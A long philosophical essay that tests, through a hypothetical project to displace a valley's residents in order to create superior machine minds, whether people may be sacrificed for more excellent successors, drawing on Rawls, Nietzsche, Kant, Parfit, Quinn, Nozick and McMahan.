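Rawls argues in section 50 of *A Theory of Justice* (1999) that a society may not organize itself by a standard of excellence at all, regardless of who would score highest. He imagines people choosing the basic principles of their society in an "original position", where they don't know their own talents, wealth or convictions. They do know that they may have religious or cultural commitments they couldn't bear to lose, that other people will have different ones, and that they share no measure of excellence. If they adopted a perfectionist principle, they might turn out to be Quakers in a country that had decided cathedrals were the highest human achievement, and their freedom and money would be at the disposal of the cathedral builders. They can't take that chance, so they choose the greatest equal liberty for everyone.

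Rawls is mainly arguing against perfectionists who add up excellence, but the Quakers would have at least as much to fear from maximax. A gambler might accept the composer's society for a one-in-a-hundred chance of being the composer. He has no such reason to accept the machine's society, where no human can be the best member. A machine with its own aims and a sense of justice might deserve a place among the choosers, since Rawls looks for these features in a person, but each chooser would still have a 100-in-101 chance of being one of the people who don't count.

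Rawls says that one person's work is often beyond question superior to another's, and that people's lives differ vastly in value when measured by the excellence of what they do. But he denies that this settles what rights they have. People who love opera may club together to pay for it, but the state may not tax others heavily for it, with nothing in return, merely because opera is a fine thing. On the same grounds, the engineers could collect donations for the valley project but could not make taxpayers fund it.

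A perfectionist will reply that Rawls assumes his conclusion in setting up the choice. The choosers reject perfectionism because he describes them as having no shared standard of excellence, and he admits that they might accept it if they started from a duty to advance knowledge and the arts. If some achievements really are better than others, why should people who must ignore this choose the principles? Rawls could answer that real citizens disagree about excellence, and that a government owes each of them a justification they could accept before it uses force. The perfectionist will say that citizens disagree about justice too, and that Rawls does not want governments to wait for unanimity before enforcing it.

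The reply works quite well for modest policies. Rawls himself says that moderate perfectionists, who weigh excellence against other aims, are "not easy to argue against". One of his examples is a society that sets aside some money for culture once it has met everyone's basic needs. Thomas Nagel, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, thinks no egalitarianism can be right if it would let fine cooking and exquisite houses disappear because not everyone can have them. But a home is a basic need, so a moderate perfectionist could fund an opera house and still have no case for evicting nine thousand people.

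Rawls also notices that a perfectionist could justify equal shares if money spent on talented people achieved less and less as the amount rose. He doubts that returns fall this way, and thinks they may stay constant or even grow. Human beings have at least some natural limit, because a violinist can practise only so many hours a day. A machine might turn every extra power station into more excellence, and then there would always be something to gain by taking what people have left.

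### Rutherford's case against Hurka

Rutherford (2018), in *Nietzsche as Perfectionist*, denies that Nietzsche held maximax. He examines three of the passages Hurka cites. He sets aside the sentence about mankind's only task because it rests on a view of nature that Nietzsche later gave up, and because Nietzsche also wanted readers to cultivate greatness in themselves. He reads the line in *Beyond Good and Evil* about sacrificing untold human beings as a description of how aristocrats see their place in the world. He adds that the people they oppressed strongly disagreed, as the French Revolution showed.

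In the third passage, a note in the *Genealogy*, Nietzsche contrasts valuing things for the good they do most people with valuing them for the good they do a few. He mocks English biologists for assuming that the majority's good matters more. Rutherford points out that Nietzsche does not claim here that the well-being of the few matters more.

He is right about the note but less convincing about the aristocrats. Nietzsche calls an aristocracy that thinks this way good and healthy, which is not a neutral description.

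Rutherford's most serious objection is to the shared goal. Nietzsche attacks moralities that require people to give up their own good for others, yet on Hurka's reading he requires exactly this of nearly everyone. Rutherford also cites *The Gay Science*, where Nietzsche writes that nature has no value until human beings give it some, and that your own ideal could never be somebody else's. So the perfectionism Rutherford finds in Nietzsche is personal. A "noble" individual forms an ideal of her own life, feels how far she is from it, and holds herself to it.

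Hurka cites other texts, and Rutherford grants that his own argument does not rule them out. One is a notebook entry in which Nietzsche calls the herd only a means. Another is section 265 of *Beyond Good and Evil*, about lesser people sacrificing themselves, though there too Nietzsche is describing what a noble soul believes. Hurka also admits that Nietzsche sometimes claims everyone seeks power for himself, and that such people could never act on a morality that required most of them to give up their own perfection for their betters. He responds by ignoring those claims, which may make the theory more consistent but makes it harder to believe that the theory was Nietzsche's.

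If Rutherford is right, the farmers in the valley have no duty to share the engineers' goal. They also have little protection, because his noble individual places little or no value on other people and recognizes no standard above her own.

### The type of human being to breed

Even if Nietzsche did hold maximax, he may have meant it only for human beings. In section 3 of *The Antichrist*, written in 1888, he says he is asking what type of man people should breed and will into existence as the most valuable, not what should replace mankind in the order of living creatures. He adds in passing that "man is an end". The German word is *Ende*, which means a finish, not a purpose as in Kant's principle that people are ends and not merely means. Nietzsche seems to be saying that the series of species stops with us, or at least that he isn't interested in what comes next.

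He adds that the more valuable type has often appeared already, but only by happy accident, and that other people feared it so much that they bred its opposite, the tame "herd animal" he associates with Christianity. He wants humanity to produce the more valuable type deliberately. He can't mean machines, since no great machine had ever appeared by accident. In the next section he calls these rare successes a kind of overman in relation to mankind as a whole, which suggests that an overman can be a human being.

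In section 2 of the same book, however, Nietzsche declares that "the weak and the botched shall perish" and that others should help them to do so. Section 3 therefore counts against getting rid of human beings to make room for something non-human, but not against getting rid of them for other reasons.

*Thus Spoke Zarathustra* is a better source for someone who wants to cite Nietzsche in favor of machine successors. When Zarathustra urges the crowd to surpass man, he adds that all beings so far have created something beyond themselves. An engineer could easily read this as encouragement. But Zarathustra also asks his listeners what *they* have done to surpass man, and elsewhere in the book he usually wants people to overcome themselves.

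Robertson (2016), in *Nietzsche and Value*, says this kind of flourishing requires people to understand their own strengths and weaknesses, bring their conflicting drives under control, set goals that express who they are, and achieve them. A person does none of these things by being replaced, even by someone who does them better.

The engineers are a partial exception. Building a great mind could be the hardest thing they ever do, and it might demand all the discipline that Nietzsche admired. But that self-overcoming would belong to the engineers, not to the farmers who lose the valley. Robertson also distinguishes flourishing from excellence in works, such as a symphony that is great in its own right. A machine might write such a symphony without flourishing at all. A Nietzschean could admire the music, but the people Nietzsche held up as models both flourish and excel.

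### The last man

In the fifth section of the prologue, Zarathustra has failed to interest the crowd in the overman, so he tries to shame them by describing the most contemptible creature he can think of, the last man. The last men have given up everything difficult. They work a little, because work is entertaining, and take a little poison now and then for pleasant dreams. They are clever and know everything that has ever happened. Nobody wants to rule or obey, and anyone who feels differently goes voluntarily to the madhouse. They live longer than anyone before them, and they say, blinking, that they have invented happiness. The crowd shouts that it wants to be like them and that Zarathustra can keep his overman.

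The last man is human, so Nietzsche wasn't thinking of artificial minds. But the million minds in the valley project would be cleverer, happier, kinder and longer-lived than we are, and the last men could claim nearly all of those advantages. If the new minds wanted nothing difficult, Nietzsche would have despised them, however numerous and happy they were. He would have thought no better of humans who kept the valley, handed all the hard work to machines and let themselves be looked after.

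### Overhumans and posthumans

Transhumanists want to use technology to overcome human limits such as ageing, and many of them look forward to posthumans, beings whose abilities would so far exceed ours that we might no longer call them human. In *A History of Transhumanist Thought*, the philosopher and transhumanist Nick Bostrom (2005) called the similarities between the posthuman and Nietzsche's overhuman (also translated "overman") superficial, and whether the overhuman is a posthuman has been disputed since. Bostrom thought that Nietzsche was hoping for personal growth and cultural refinement in a few exceptional people, and was not thinking of technology. He judged that transhumanists, who care about individual liberty and everyone's welfare, have at least as much in common with John Stuart Mill as with Nietzsche.

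The philosopher Stefan Lorenz Sorgner (2009), in *Nietzsche, the Overhuman, and Transhumanism*, answered that Nietzsche and the transhumanists are fundamentally similar. Both think that human nature changes and that people can help change it. On Sorgner's reading, someone like Goethe stands at the upper limit of humanity, and the overhuman would be an evolutionary step beyond it. Nietzsche expected education to prepare the way, but Sorgner argues that he never ruled out technology, and that altering people's genes resembles educating them more than we tend to suppose.

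Several replies followed in 2010. Michael Hauskeller sided with Bostrom. He argued that transhumanists want to improve human life by fairly conventional standards, whereas Nietzsche wanted to overturn those standards and scorned people who set out to improve mankind. Max More, a founder of modern transhumanism, supported Sorgner and said that Nietzsche had directly influenced his own ideas.

More's testimony shows that Nietzsche inspired some transhumanists, but people can be inspired by a book they have misread. Zarathustra's comparison of human beings with apes is better evidence for Sorgner's view, since it suggests a gap as wide as the one between species. But in *Ecce Homo*, also from 1888, Nietzsche complains that "scholarly oxen" have suspected him of Darwinism because of the word "overman". Bostrom therefore seems closer to Nietzsche's later view, though *Zarathustra* alone allows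 either reading.

Even if Sorgner is right, his view has limited bearing on whether present people may be sacrificed for superior successors. His overhumans come from human beings who educate or alter themselves and their children. A society could have such successors without displacing anyone, and nothing in his argument implies that a machine with no human ancestors would qualify as an overhuman.

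### Maximax without Nietzsche

A philosopher can accept maximax because she finds it plausible, whatever Nietzsche thought. She then has to decide what excellence is and who can have it.

She might say that excellence is the full development of *human* nature. A machine could not then score 500 or any other number. Cheetahs run faster than any sprinter, but nobody thinks this makes an Olympic final pointless, because the race is about how fast a human being can run. On this version, society must keep its most excellent human being and whoever that person depends on, but everyone else is no safer than before.

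Hurka finds a measure in Nietzsche that would also apply to machines. If the will to power is the essence of everything, as Nietzsche sometimes says, then a human being has more of it than a mollusc, a mollusc has more than a stone, and there is no obvious reason to exclude machines. Individuals exercise more power when their goals reach further into the future, affect more people and fit together better.

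Hurka sketches a way to count how well goals fit together. Each goal that someone achieves earns one point, plus one for every other goal achieved as a means to it. Seven unconnected goals are worth seven points. If six of them serve the seventh, the total is thirteen. If four serve two others, two for each, and those two serve the last, the total is seventeen. He doesn't mean the numbers literally and wants only to show that this fit is measurable in principle.

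A machine that coordinated millions of tasks to keep a railway running for a century could easily outscore Beethoven on a count like this, which seems a good reason to doubt that the count captures what we admire in him. However, Hurka adds that the goal uniting a person's drives must be one the person desires, if only unconsciously, so a machine that desired nothing would score nothing.

She could also hold that great works are valuable in themselves, whoever or whatever makes them, a view the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy classes as nonhumanistic perfectionism. A machine without desires could then still set the peak by proving a great theorem. But if the peak is the greatest work of all time, past works count too, and humanity may be dispensable even without such a machine. If nobody will ever surpass Shakespeare, the rule implies that it does not matter whether anyone is alive after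 him.

If the machine does count, maximax permits its builders to do a great deal to the hundred amateurs. The builders may ask for help, and anyone whose help would improve the machine has a duty to give it. They must take land and money whenever these would raise its excellence even slightly. They may expose people to any danger that doesn't lower the expected peak. If the amateurs make no difference to the machine, the builders may stop them having children, take control of their affairs or kill them, because these outcomes tie with leaving them alone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that people sacrificed in this way would at least be contributing to a goal they ought to share, if they are perfectionists of the same kind, but this is little comfort to people who aren't.

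A perfectionist can avoid this by treating excellence as one aim among several and accepting independent limits on what people may do to each other. She can still believe the machine is the most excellent thing that has ever existed. But if those limits protect people's homes, she will need the farmers' consent, or a better reason than the machine's excellence, before she takes their land.

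## What it is to treat people merely as means

Immanuel Kant's Formula of Humanity, stated in the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), requires us to treat humanity, in ourselves and in everyone else, "always at the same time as an end, never merely as a means". Kant used "humanity" to mean the ability to set goals for oneself and choose rationally how to pursue them, not the human species.

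The formula combines a ban on using people merely as means with a wider demand to treat them as ends. Samuel Kerstein explains in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Treating Persons as Means* that, for Kant, a man who shows contempt for his neighbour acts wrongly even if he isn't using the neighbour for anything. The whole case against replacement can't rest on the ban, because killing or displacing people for the sake of better beings often isn't a clear example of using them, even though it sounds like one.

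### Price and dignity

Kant held that everything people value has either a price or dignity. A thing has a price if an equivalent can replace it, as one bag of cement can replace another. In a passage McManus quotes in *Kant's Theory of Human Dignity*, Kant distinguishes a market price, which depends on people's needs, from a "fancy price", which depends on their tastes. Only morality, and "humanity insofar as it is capable of morality", has dignity. What has dignity has no equivalent, so nothing else, however good, can make up for its loss.

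On this view, a government that offers better minds in exchange for the nine thousand residents of the valley has misunderstood what kind of thing a resident is, whether it offers a million minds or a billion.

Kant also wrote that talents have a price: skill and diligence at work have a market price, and wit and lively imagination have a fancy price. An employer can reasonably pay more for a better engineer, but the engineer doesn't have more dignity than his colleagues, because dignity comes from being capable of morality at all. Similarly, a professor of constitutional law gets one vote, the same as her plumber, even though she understands elections better.

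Scholars dispute what gives people this standing, though neither side bases it on intelligence. Dean, in *Glasgow's Conception of Kantian Humanity*, argues against the view that every being capable of rational choice has it, even without a good will. If it depends on a good will, a kind but slow farmhand is an end in himself, while a brilliant swindler may not be.

The formula protects rational successors for the same reason. If the new minds can set their own goals and act on moral reasons, the government must not build them and then force them to run the sewage works, or wipe one to free its hardware for two better ones. Nor must they do such things to us. The formula gives less protection to minds that can feel but not reason, to chimpanzees, and perhaps to newborn babies, but one can widen it to cover them. The British philosopher Derek Parfit suggested, in *What We Could Rationally Will*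 (2002), that we should never regard any conscious being as a mere tool.

However, dignity belongs to each person, not to the species, so the formula doesn't explain what would be bad about everyone freely deciding to have no children.

### What "merely" means

People use each other as means every day. A passenger uses a bus driver to get across town, and the driver uses the passenger to earn a living. Kant's example of using someone *merely* as a means is a man who borrows money with a promise to repay it that he doesn't intend to keep. Kant says the lender can't possibly agree to this treatment or share the borrower's end.

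The philosopher Onora O'Neill builds on the remark about agreement. On her account, you treat someone merely as a means if you give him no chance to keep out of your plan by refusing. The lender can't refuse to fund a lie he doesn't know about, and a mugger will take your wallet whatever you say. But a collapsed jogger can't refuse either, and a passer-by who restarts his heart does nothing wrong.

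We could say instead that you must not *make* someone unable to consent. This rule doesn't forbid what the passer-by does, but it also doesn't forbid a man from assaulting a victim whom somebody else has drugged. It does forbid a husband from deceiving his sister-in-law because she would give away his wife's surprise party. Kleingeld argues in *How to Use Someone 'Merely as a Means'* that anyone who uses another person must, as a matter of principle, make that use conditional on the person's actual consent. Kerstein replies that a doctor might then wrong an unconscious patient by trying, as part of a study, the one experimental treatment that could save him.

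Another account starts from Kant's remark about sharing an end. On one version, you can't share my end if achieving it would defeat an end you wouldn't give up. A healthy patient who wants to attend his daughter's wedding can't share a surgeon's end of removing his heart. This account rightly condemns the surgeon, but Kerstein (2009), in *Treating Others Merely as Means*, points out that it also seems to condemn tennis players. Each finalist in a tournament needs an opponent to beat, and neither can share the other's end of winning.

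Parfit took the word "merely" more literally. We treat someone merely as a means if we use her and regard her as nothing more than a tool, to treat in whatever way best serves our aims. A scientist regards her laboratory animals this way if she would cause them any amount of pain to get better data, but not if she accepts worse data to spare them pain, although she uses them in both cases.

### The gangster and the bandits

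Parfit used this account to argue that Kant's ban is a poor guide to which *acts* are wrong. He imagines a gangster who sees a coffee seller as he would a vending machine, and would rob her if it were worth the trouble. It isn't, so he pays for his coffee. He has treated her merely as a means, but his paying for the coffee isn't wrong.

The account also fails in the other direction. In the 1930s, bandits in China stopped a boat carrying Parfit's mother. Their principles allowed them to take only half of anyone's property, so they let her keep either her engagement ring or her wedding ring. Because they held to a moral limit, they didn't treat her merely as a means, though they may well have wronged her.

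Parfit tried to repair the principle. One version in his book *On What Matters* (2011), quoted in *Parfit's Mere Means Principles* (2013), forbids treating anyone merely as a means, or coming close to it, if the act is likely to harm that person. This lets the gangster buy his coffee. But in the earlier lectures Parfit had imagined a case where the same gangster can save his child from a machine only by bruising a stranger's leg. The gangster cares nothing for the stranger, but anyone else would be justified in causing so slight an injury to save a child, and his attitude doesn't make the rescue wrong. Parfit concluded that the ban should apply to attitudes, and that acts need a separate test. He suggested that it is wrong to harm people without their consent unless doing so is the only way to achieve a good aim and the harm is not too great for that aim.

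Parfit's account of "merely" has a strange consequence. Suppose a runaway train will kill five people unless you drop a woman named White through a trapdoor into its path. Parfit thinks White could rationally agree to this, since she would have good enough reason either to save herself or to save the five. He says that if you would treat people only in ways they could rationally agree to, you aren't treating White merely as a means, even if she refuses. Kerstein notes that, by the same reasoning, a surgeon who takes a healthy patient's organs while the patient begs for his life might not be treating him merely as a means.

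Parfit allows that killing White may be wrong for some other reason. But when people complain of being treated merely as a means, they usually object to the role someone forced them to play. They would take little comfort in hearing that they could rationally have chosen that role, or that the person who forced them has principles.

### Four groups in the valley

In *Actions, intentions, and consequences*, Quinn (1989) pays more attention to the victim's role. He calls harm direct when it comes to people because an agent deliberately involved them in something to further the agent's purpose. An opportunistic agent profits from the victim's presence, while an eliminative agent removes a difficulty the victim presents. A rough way to distinguish them is to ask whether the agent would be worse off if the victim had never existed. A bank robber who uses a customer as a shield would be worse off,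 but one who shoots the guard blocking the door would not.

The valley project uses its engineers much as a hospital uses its nurses. If the engineers know what they are building and can leave, the project doesn't use them merely as means. But suppose recruiters tell them that the new minds will run the railways, when the plan is for the minds to inherit the country. The engineers can't agree to the real plan because they haven't been told about it, so they are in the same position as Kant's lender.

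Poverty can also make consent count for less. Kerstein describes a rich man who offers to educate a poor woman's children if she becomes his slave. Many people think he treats her merely as a means even though she understands the offer and accepts it. An engineer whose only alternative is hunger may have a similar complaint. Kant might have objected to some volunteers who were neither poor nor deceived, since he thought people could use *themselves* merely as means, for example by committing suicide to escape pain, but an engineer who gives up her weekends is not doing anything like that.

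Suppose the government drafts two thousand residents to pour concrete under guard. They have no chance to refuse, and a man who is trying to keep his farm can't share the aim of flooding it. The foremen benefit from the conscripts' presence because they need their labour, so this is opportunistic agency. Parfit's account could still excuse a foreman who never hits anyone and sincerely believes that the conscripts could rationally have chosen to help, which seems a good reason not to rely on it here.

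A defender of the draft might reply that countries also conscript soldiers. Fischer, Ravizza and Copp (1993) observe in *Quinn on Double Effect* that a commander who orders troops into battle in a justified war deliberately involves them in something that kills some of them, but presumably doesn't violate their rights. If conscription for such a war is acceptable, that is probably because the army protects a country the soldiers share, whereas the residents are pouring concrete for something meant to replace their country.

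**The starved.** Farther down the river, the government has covered wheat fields with solar panels and diverted the water to cool the machines. Bread becomes scarce, and several hundred people die. Nobody wanted them to die, and the project would have gone just as well if they had found food elsewhere. The project uses their land and water, but not the people themselves, so their deaths are a side effect and the harm is indirect.

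The same deaths could call for a different description if the officials had other plans. Officials who let the hunger continue because hungry men will pour concrete for very little pay are using the hungry to get cheap labour. If they are counting on the hunger to empty the land, they are treating the hungry as obstacles to be removed.

Suppose the government gives its remaining grain to the engineers because they are useful. A complaint by the philosopher Frances Kamm might apply here. *The Mere Means Objection*, a utilitarian discussion, quotes her as saying that when we save a person because she can produce extra benefits, we treat people "merely as means", since we reject the others for not being a means. She has a point about unequal treatment, but it is odd to say that officials used the hungry people they rejected, since those people are complaining that they were rejected for not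 being useful.

If soldiers shoot a group of residents who are about to win a court order that would stop the project, they intend to harm the residents but gain nothing from their presence. The project would have gone better if those residents had never been born. Kerstein imagines an usher who shoves a spectator aside to reach a child slipping through a balcony railing. She does something to the spectator for the sake of an end, but arguably doesn't use him, because he is simply in her way. The soldiers would be using the people they killed, however, if they hung the bodies from a bridge to frighten other residents.

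This is eliminative agency, and some philosophers think it is easier to justify in certain cases. *On Killing Threats as a Means* (2015) discusses Jonathan Quong's argument that you may kill an innocent person who threatens your life, because you are only eliminating the threat, but may not use a bystander as a tool for survival. The paper accepts the distinction as plausible but denies that it is enough to justify the killing. Quong's argument would not help the soldiers anyway, because people who go to court threaten a project, not a life. If the minds already existed and a saboteur was about to destroy one, someone might be entitled to stop him by force, just as if he were about to kill a human being.

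Only the conscripts are clearly used merely as means. That doesn't make conscription the worst thing the government does, since most people would rather pour concrete for a year than starve or be shot.

### Wrongs that don't involve using anyone

An official could starve hundreds of people and shoot dozens without using anyone merely as a means, if the only people he used were well-informed volunteers he had hired. Kant's formula also requires us to treat people as ends, so we can object that he hardly treats the people he kills that way. But "treat people as ends" is vague, and philosophers have proposed several more definite protections.

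The simplest is the right not to be seriously harmed. The residents who die have a right not to be killed, whether the soldiers want their labour or only want them gone. Parfit reports that the philosopher Judith Thomson thought nobody may violate this right, however many lives doing so would save, though she allowed that you may bruise one person's leg to save another's life.

It is less clear that the starved can appeal to this right, because the government may say that it merely failed to feed them. Quinn argued in a companion paper that harmful action is harder to justify than harmful inaction. If the government spends money on computers instead of famine relief, that looks like inaction. But if it takes people's fields and diverts their river, it has acted, and can't deny that it caused the resulting hunger.

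The American philosopher Robert Nozick treated rights as side constraints, which limit how you may pursue any goal. A builder with a duty not to trespass may not trespass once to stop two other people from trespassing, because the duty does not give the builder a goal of minimizing trespass. Nozick wrote that people may not be "sacrificed or used for the achieving of other ends without their consent". The word "sacrificed" extends the protection to people who are merely in the way.

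Nozick thought this followed from Kant's principle, and Parfit disagreed. Suppose you can escape a deadly machine only by injuring a bystander. Destroying one of her fingers would save your life but leave you paralysed, and destroying two would leave you unharmed. If you destroy one and accept paralysis to spare her the second, you have harmed her as a means, but it would be absurd to say that you regard her as a mere tool. Parfit is right about this, but Nozick doesn't need to claim that you see her as a tool, because she can object to losing even one finger without claiming it.

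Side constraints may do little to protect people from starvation if the builders never steal anything. The builders could buy every wheat field at the market price, and the people who went hungry would be tenants and labourers who had owned no wheat. Nozick saw this difficulty and thought that nobody may acquire the only water hole in a desert and charge whatever he likes. A government that buys up a region's food supply is in much the same position.

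### Double effect and its limits

Catholic thinkers developed another way to assess such cases, the doctrine of double effect. It holds that causing harm as a side effect of pursuing a good end can be permissible even when causing the same harm as a means to it would be wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* illustrates this with two bombers. One kills civilians to break the enemy's will. The other bombs a military target, knowing that civilians nearby will die. Many people condemn the first but not the second, even if both kill the same number.

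Causing such a side effect is still permissible only if the act itself is acceptable, the harm isn't what produces the good, and the good is large enough to justify the harm. The political philosopher Michael Walzer added that those who cause the harm must be willing to accept some risk or loss of their own to reduce it. The government would have to put the panels on poorer land or bring in grain, even if this delayed the new minds by ten years. It couldn't excuse the hunger simply by saying that it hadn't meant anyone to starve.

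The doctrine condemns the shootings, but an official might claim that he intended only the victims' absence from court, not their deaths. Philippa Foot used a story already well known to philosophers to show what is wrong with this kind of claim. A fat man is stuck in the mouth of a cave, and the explorers trapped behind him will drown unless they blow him out with dynamite. They can't plausibly claim that they intend only to blow him to pieces and merely foresee that he will die. Everyone sees that his death is too close to what they intend for the distinction to excuse them, but nobody has said exactly how close an effect must be to count as intended. In *Revising the Doctrine of Double Effect*, McMahan (1994) considers the objection that the doctrine would permit almost anything if people could describe their intentions this narrowly.

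Quinn's idea of direct harm avoids this problem because it requires only that the explorers deliberately do something to the fat man that kills him, not that they intend his death. But Fischer and colleagues argue that his definition is too broad. Jack wants to be alone with Mary in the library, so he sends Sam away with a lie about music at the coffeehouse, and a drunk driver kills Sam on the way. Jack has deliberately involved Sam in his plans, and harm has resulted, but he is not much like a terror bomber. *Three Cheers for Double Effect* (2014) defends a version of Quinn's distinction for cases in which the agent foresees the harm, which clears Jack but not the soldiers.

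The condition that the good must be large enough is a bigger problem for the starved. People who think a million happier minds would be an enormous good will also think it large enough to justify several hundred deaths, perhaps several million. Parfit's test for harmful acts has the same weakness. We can't use either to protect anyone until we know how much good it does to create superior beings, and the two sides disagree about that.

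Psychological research also gives us a reason to be careful with the distinction. Joshua Knobe found that people are more likely to call a result intentional if they disapprove of it. So an opponent of the project will be inclined to say the government starved people on purpose, while a supporter will see the same deaths as a regrettable side effect.

Some philosophers, including T. M. Scanlon, deny that intentions affect which acts are permissible. They think a bad intention shows a flaw in how the agent decided. *A Problem for the Doctrine of Double Effect* (Reibetanz 1998) argues against Quinn that if an offensive reason for acting makes an act wrong, it should also make seemingly permissible acts wrong when people do them for such reasons.

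### When using one person would protect a thousand

Consequentialists have a more basic objection to constraints. Suppose a rival country is about to force a thousand people to work on its own machines, and the only way to stop it is to conscript one programmer, who refuses to help. A strict side constraint forbids conscripting her. Consequentialists ask why, if forced labour is so terrible, we should not impose it once to prevent it a thousand times. In his London Review of Books review of *On What Matters*, Allan Gibbard similarly asks how letting five people die respects their humanity, if killing one person for his organs fails to respect his.

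*Objective Double Effect and the Avoidance of Narcissism* argues that a benefit gives us a weaker reason to act when we get it by imposing a burden on someone else. Freeing a thousand people from forced labour therefore gives us a weaker reason to conscript the programmer than to pay a ransom, even though their freedom matters just as much in both cases. This is a better reply than saying that we should avoid doing wrong ourselves, which would mean little to the people facing forced labour.

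The best answer, which Kamm and Thomas Nagel have developed, concerns people's standing. Quinn objected to the presumption that a victim is available for someone else's purposes. If we may conscript the programmer whenever doing so would protect more people, she is available, and so is everyone else, including the thousand people we are trying to protect. If we may not conscript her, the rival country still wrongs the thousand, but they remain people whom nobody may conscript. A constraint isn't meant to minimise violations, so its sometimes failing to do so is no objection to it.

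The thousand might reply that they would gladly give up this standing to stay out of the labour camp. They might also ask why being someone others must *save* isn't an equally valuable standing. I don't think the answer removes this problem, and many defenders of constraints would allow them to be broken if that saved enough people.

But the consequentialist's objection is strongest when somebody needs rescuing, and nobody in the valley does. If the government leaves the farmers alone, the million minds will never exist, so the government will not have abandoned them to anything. A defender of the project therefore can't simply reuse the argument about the programmer. He must first show either that failing to create happy beings is a harm comparable to letting people suffer, or that the good of creating them can override the farmers' claims even if failing to create them is not such a harm.

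## Whether superior beings would have stronger moral claims

Most people who would stop the surgeon in Transplant from killing his healthy patient would let him take a kidney from a pig. If the successors were as far above us as we are above pigs, perhaps they could treat us the same way. The argument goes like this:

1. We may use animals for our own benefit, and even kill them.
2. We may do so because their mental capacities are far lower than ours.
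3. The successors' capacities would exceed ours by at least as much as ours exceed those of animals.
4. So the successors may use us for their benefit, and even kill us.
5. If they may do so, we may do it on their behalf, as a butcher may kill a pig for somebody else's dinner.

Someone who accepts this argument can agree that the valley's residents have rights against each other and against the government, but will add that those rights give way when the new minds need something.

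### Pigs, mice and chimpanzees

The simplest reply is that the first premise is false. People in the United States slaughter billions of animals a year, most of them after long periods of suffering. McMahan (2009) writes in *Cognitive Disability and Cognitive Enhancement* that people do this for the difference in pleasure between a meal with meat and one without, which he considers trivial. If he is right, we have been wronging pigs, and successors who farmed us would wrong us too.

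This reply works better against an appeal to farming than against an appeal to medical research. Many vegetarians think a researcher may kill mice to find a cure for leukaemia. If they are right, a defender of the argument can use a weaker premise, that we may use animals when the benefit is large enough, and conclude that the successors may experiment on us to cure their own diseases. To reject that premise, we would have to give up such research as well as farming.

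McMahan also raises a problem for the second premise. Some conscious human beings have had, from birth, mental capacities and potential no higher than a chimpanzee's. Most people think a surgeon may kill a chimpanzee if its organs would save a human adult. Nobody suggests that the surgeon may kill one of these human beings, even to save several others. But if the chimpanzee's low capacities make it permissible to kill it, then killing these people should be permissible too. McMahan thinks nobody has answered this problem satisfactorily. He also doubts that membership of the human species explains the difference, since most people accept killing a human embryo or fetus for reasons that would not justify killing an adult.

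Anyone who relies on the second premise must therefore either accept a conclusion almost everyone finds monstrous or treat chimpanzees much better. Treating chimpanzees better is easier, but the argument then loses one of its main examples.

### Degrees and thresholds

If moral status depends on mental capacities, it might rise with them, or it might be the same for every being whose capacities reach some minimum.

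*Arbitrariness and the threshold for moral status* gives the philosopher Shelly Kagan's theory as an example of the first view. Kagan thinks that every animal that can feel has some moral status, but that an elephant's interests matter more than a lizard's comparable interests. Such a view gives no obvious reason to treat human status as the highest possible, so minds far above ours would have a higher status. The difficulty is that human beings also differ from one another, so unless the theory ignores small differences, it implies that a brilliant woman's toothache matters more than her less brilliant brother's.

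Rawls held the second view. He thought that being a moral person was a "range property", like being inside a circle, where every point is equally inside even though some are nearer the centre. On his view, anyone with at least a minimal capacity for a sense of justice and for a conception of their own good has the same claim to justice as everyone else. Successors with these capacities would therefore have the same claim as we do, and greater intelligence would not strengthen it.

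In 2009 the American philosopher Allen Buchanan applied a similar idea to people with technologically enhanced minds. He argued that what matters is whether a being can hold others accountable and be accountable to them, by giving and responding to reasons. Someone who did this better than we do would be, in words McMahan quotes, "an enhanced person, not a new kind of being". This seems right about promises, for example. If one of the new minds promises a farmer that it won't touch her well, she can hold it to that, and thinking a thousand times faster than she does doesn't reduce what it owes her.

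Critics call any such threshold arbitrary. If the capacity to reason comes in degrees, they see no reason why a being at degree 5 should have full status when a being at degree 4 does not. Buchanan answers that the boundary may be fuzzy even though many cases on either side of it are clear. *Arbitrariness and the threshold for moral status* rejects this answer because even a fuzzy boundary needs a justification for its location. The paper proposes that crossing the threshold makes only a moderate difference to a being's status, and that large differences come mainly from how far beings are from it. It concludes that nobody has a principled way to believe both that all persons are equal and that persons rank far above animals.

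The paper recommends giving up the claim that we are superior to animals, which would undermine the first premise of the argument from animals. Giving up equality instead would be more dangerous for us. If distance from the threshold matters among beings below it, it presumably also matters among beings above it, and the new minds would be far above it.

### Lower than us, or too low

The second premise is ambiguous. Perhaps we may use a pig because it ranks below us. Or perhaps we may use it because it can't do certain things, such as make a promise or understand a reason, which would be true even if no higher being existed. Only the first reading supports the conclusion about successors. On the second, people will still be able to make promises after the new minds arrive, so they will keep whatever protection that ability gives them.

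Nozick pointed out in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) that ordinary experience cannot settle which reading is correct. He described three kinds of moral status. Beings with the highest status may not be sacrificed for anyone else. Those with the middle status may be sacrificed only for higher beings, and those with the lowest status may be sacrificed for higher beings or for their equals. We tend to put ourselves at the top and animals at the bottom, but Nozick asked whether we might belong in the middle. No higher beings have ever turned up, so even if we had the middle status, it would never yet have been permissible to sacrifice us for anyone else.

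Agar (2012), in *Why is it possible to enhance moral status*, thinks the evidence favours the comparative reading. We feed carrots to rabbits, and we perform lethal experiments on rhesus monkeys to find treatments for human diseases. Agar infers from these cases that, in general, beings of higher status may use beings of lower status. But carrots and monkeys also lack abilities that persons have, such as making promises and answering for their conduct. The examples therefore don't show whether it is permissible to use them because they rank below us or because they lack these abilities.

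### Whether anything could rank above a person

Buchanan's view also casts doubt on the third premise. The successors may exceed us in speed and memory by more than we exceed pigs, but if they can only do more of what we already do, the gap between them and us may differ in kind from the gap between us and pigs. Pigs can't follow contracts at all, while people can follow even very long ones, if slowly.

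McMahan imagines "supra-persons", whose mental capacities exceed ours by more than ours exceed those of the highest animals. If it is permissible to kill an innocent person when nothing else would prevent the murder of about a thousand others, McMahan thinks it could also be permissible to kill one person to save nine hundred supra-persons. Killing one supra-person, however, might be justified only if it saved two thousand ordinary people. All persons might be equal to each other, and so might all supra-persons, who would be above a second threshold.

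This difference is far smaller than the argument from animals requires. Many people would kill a pig to save one human life, or just for food. A person who may be killed only to save nine hundred supra-persons is still very well protected. McMahan also stipulates that supra-persons live longer and have a greater capacity for well-being, so the different numbers may reflect how much each would lose by dying rather than a difference in status.

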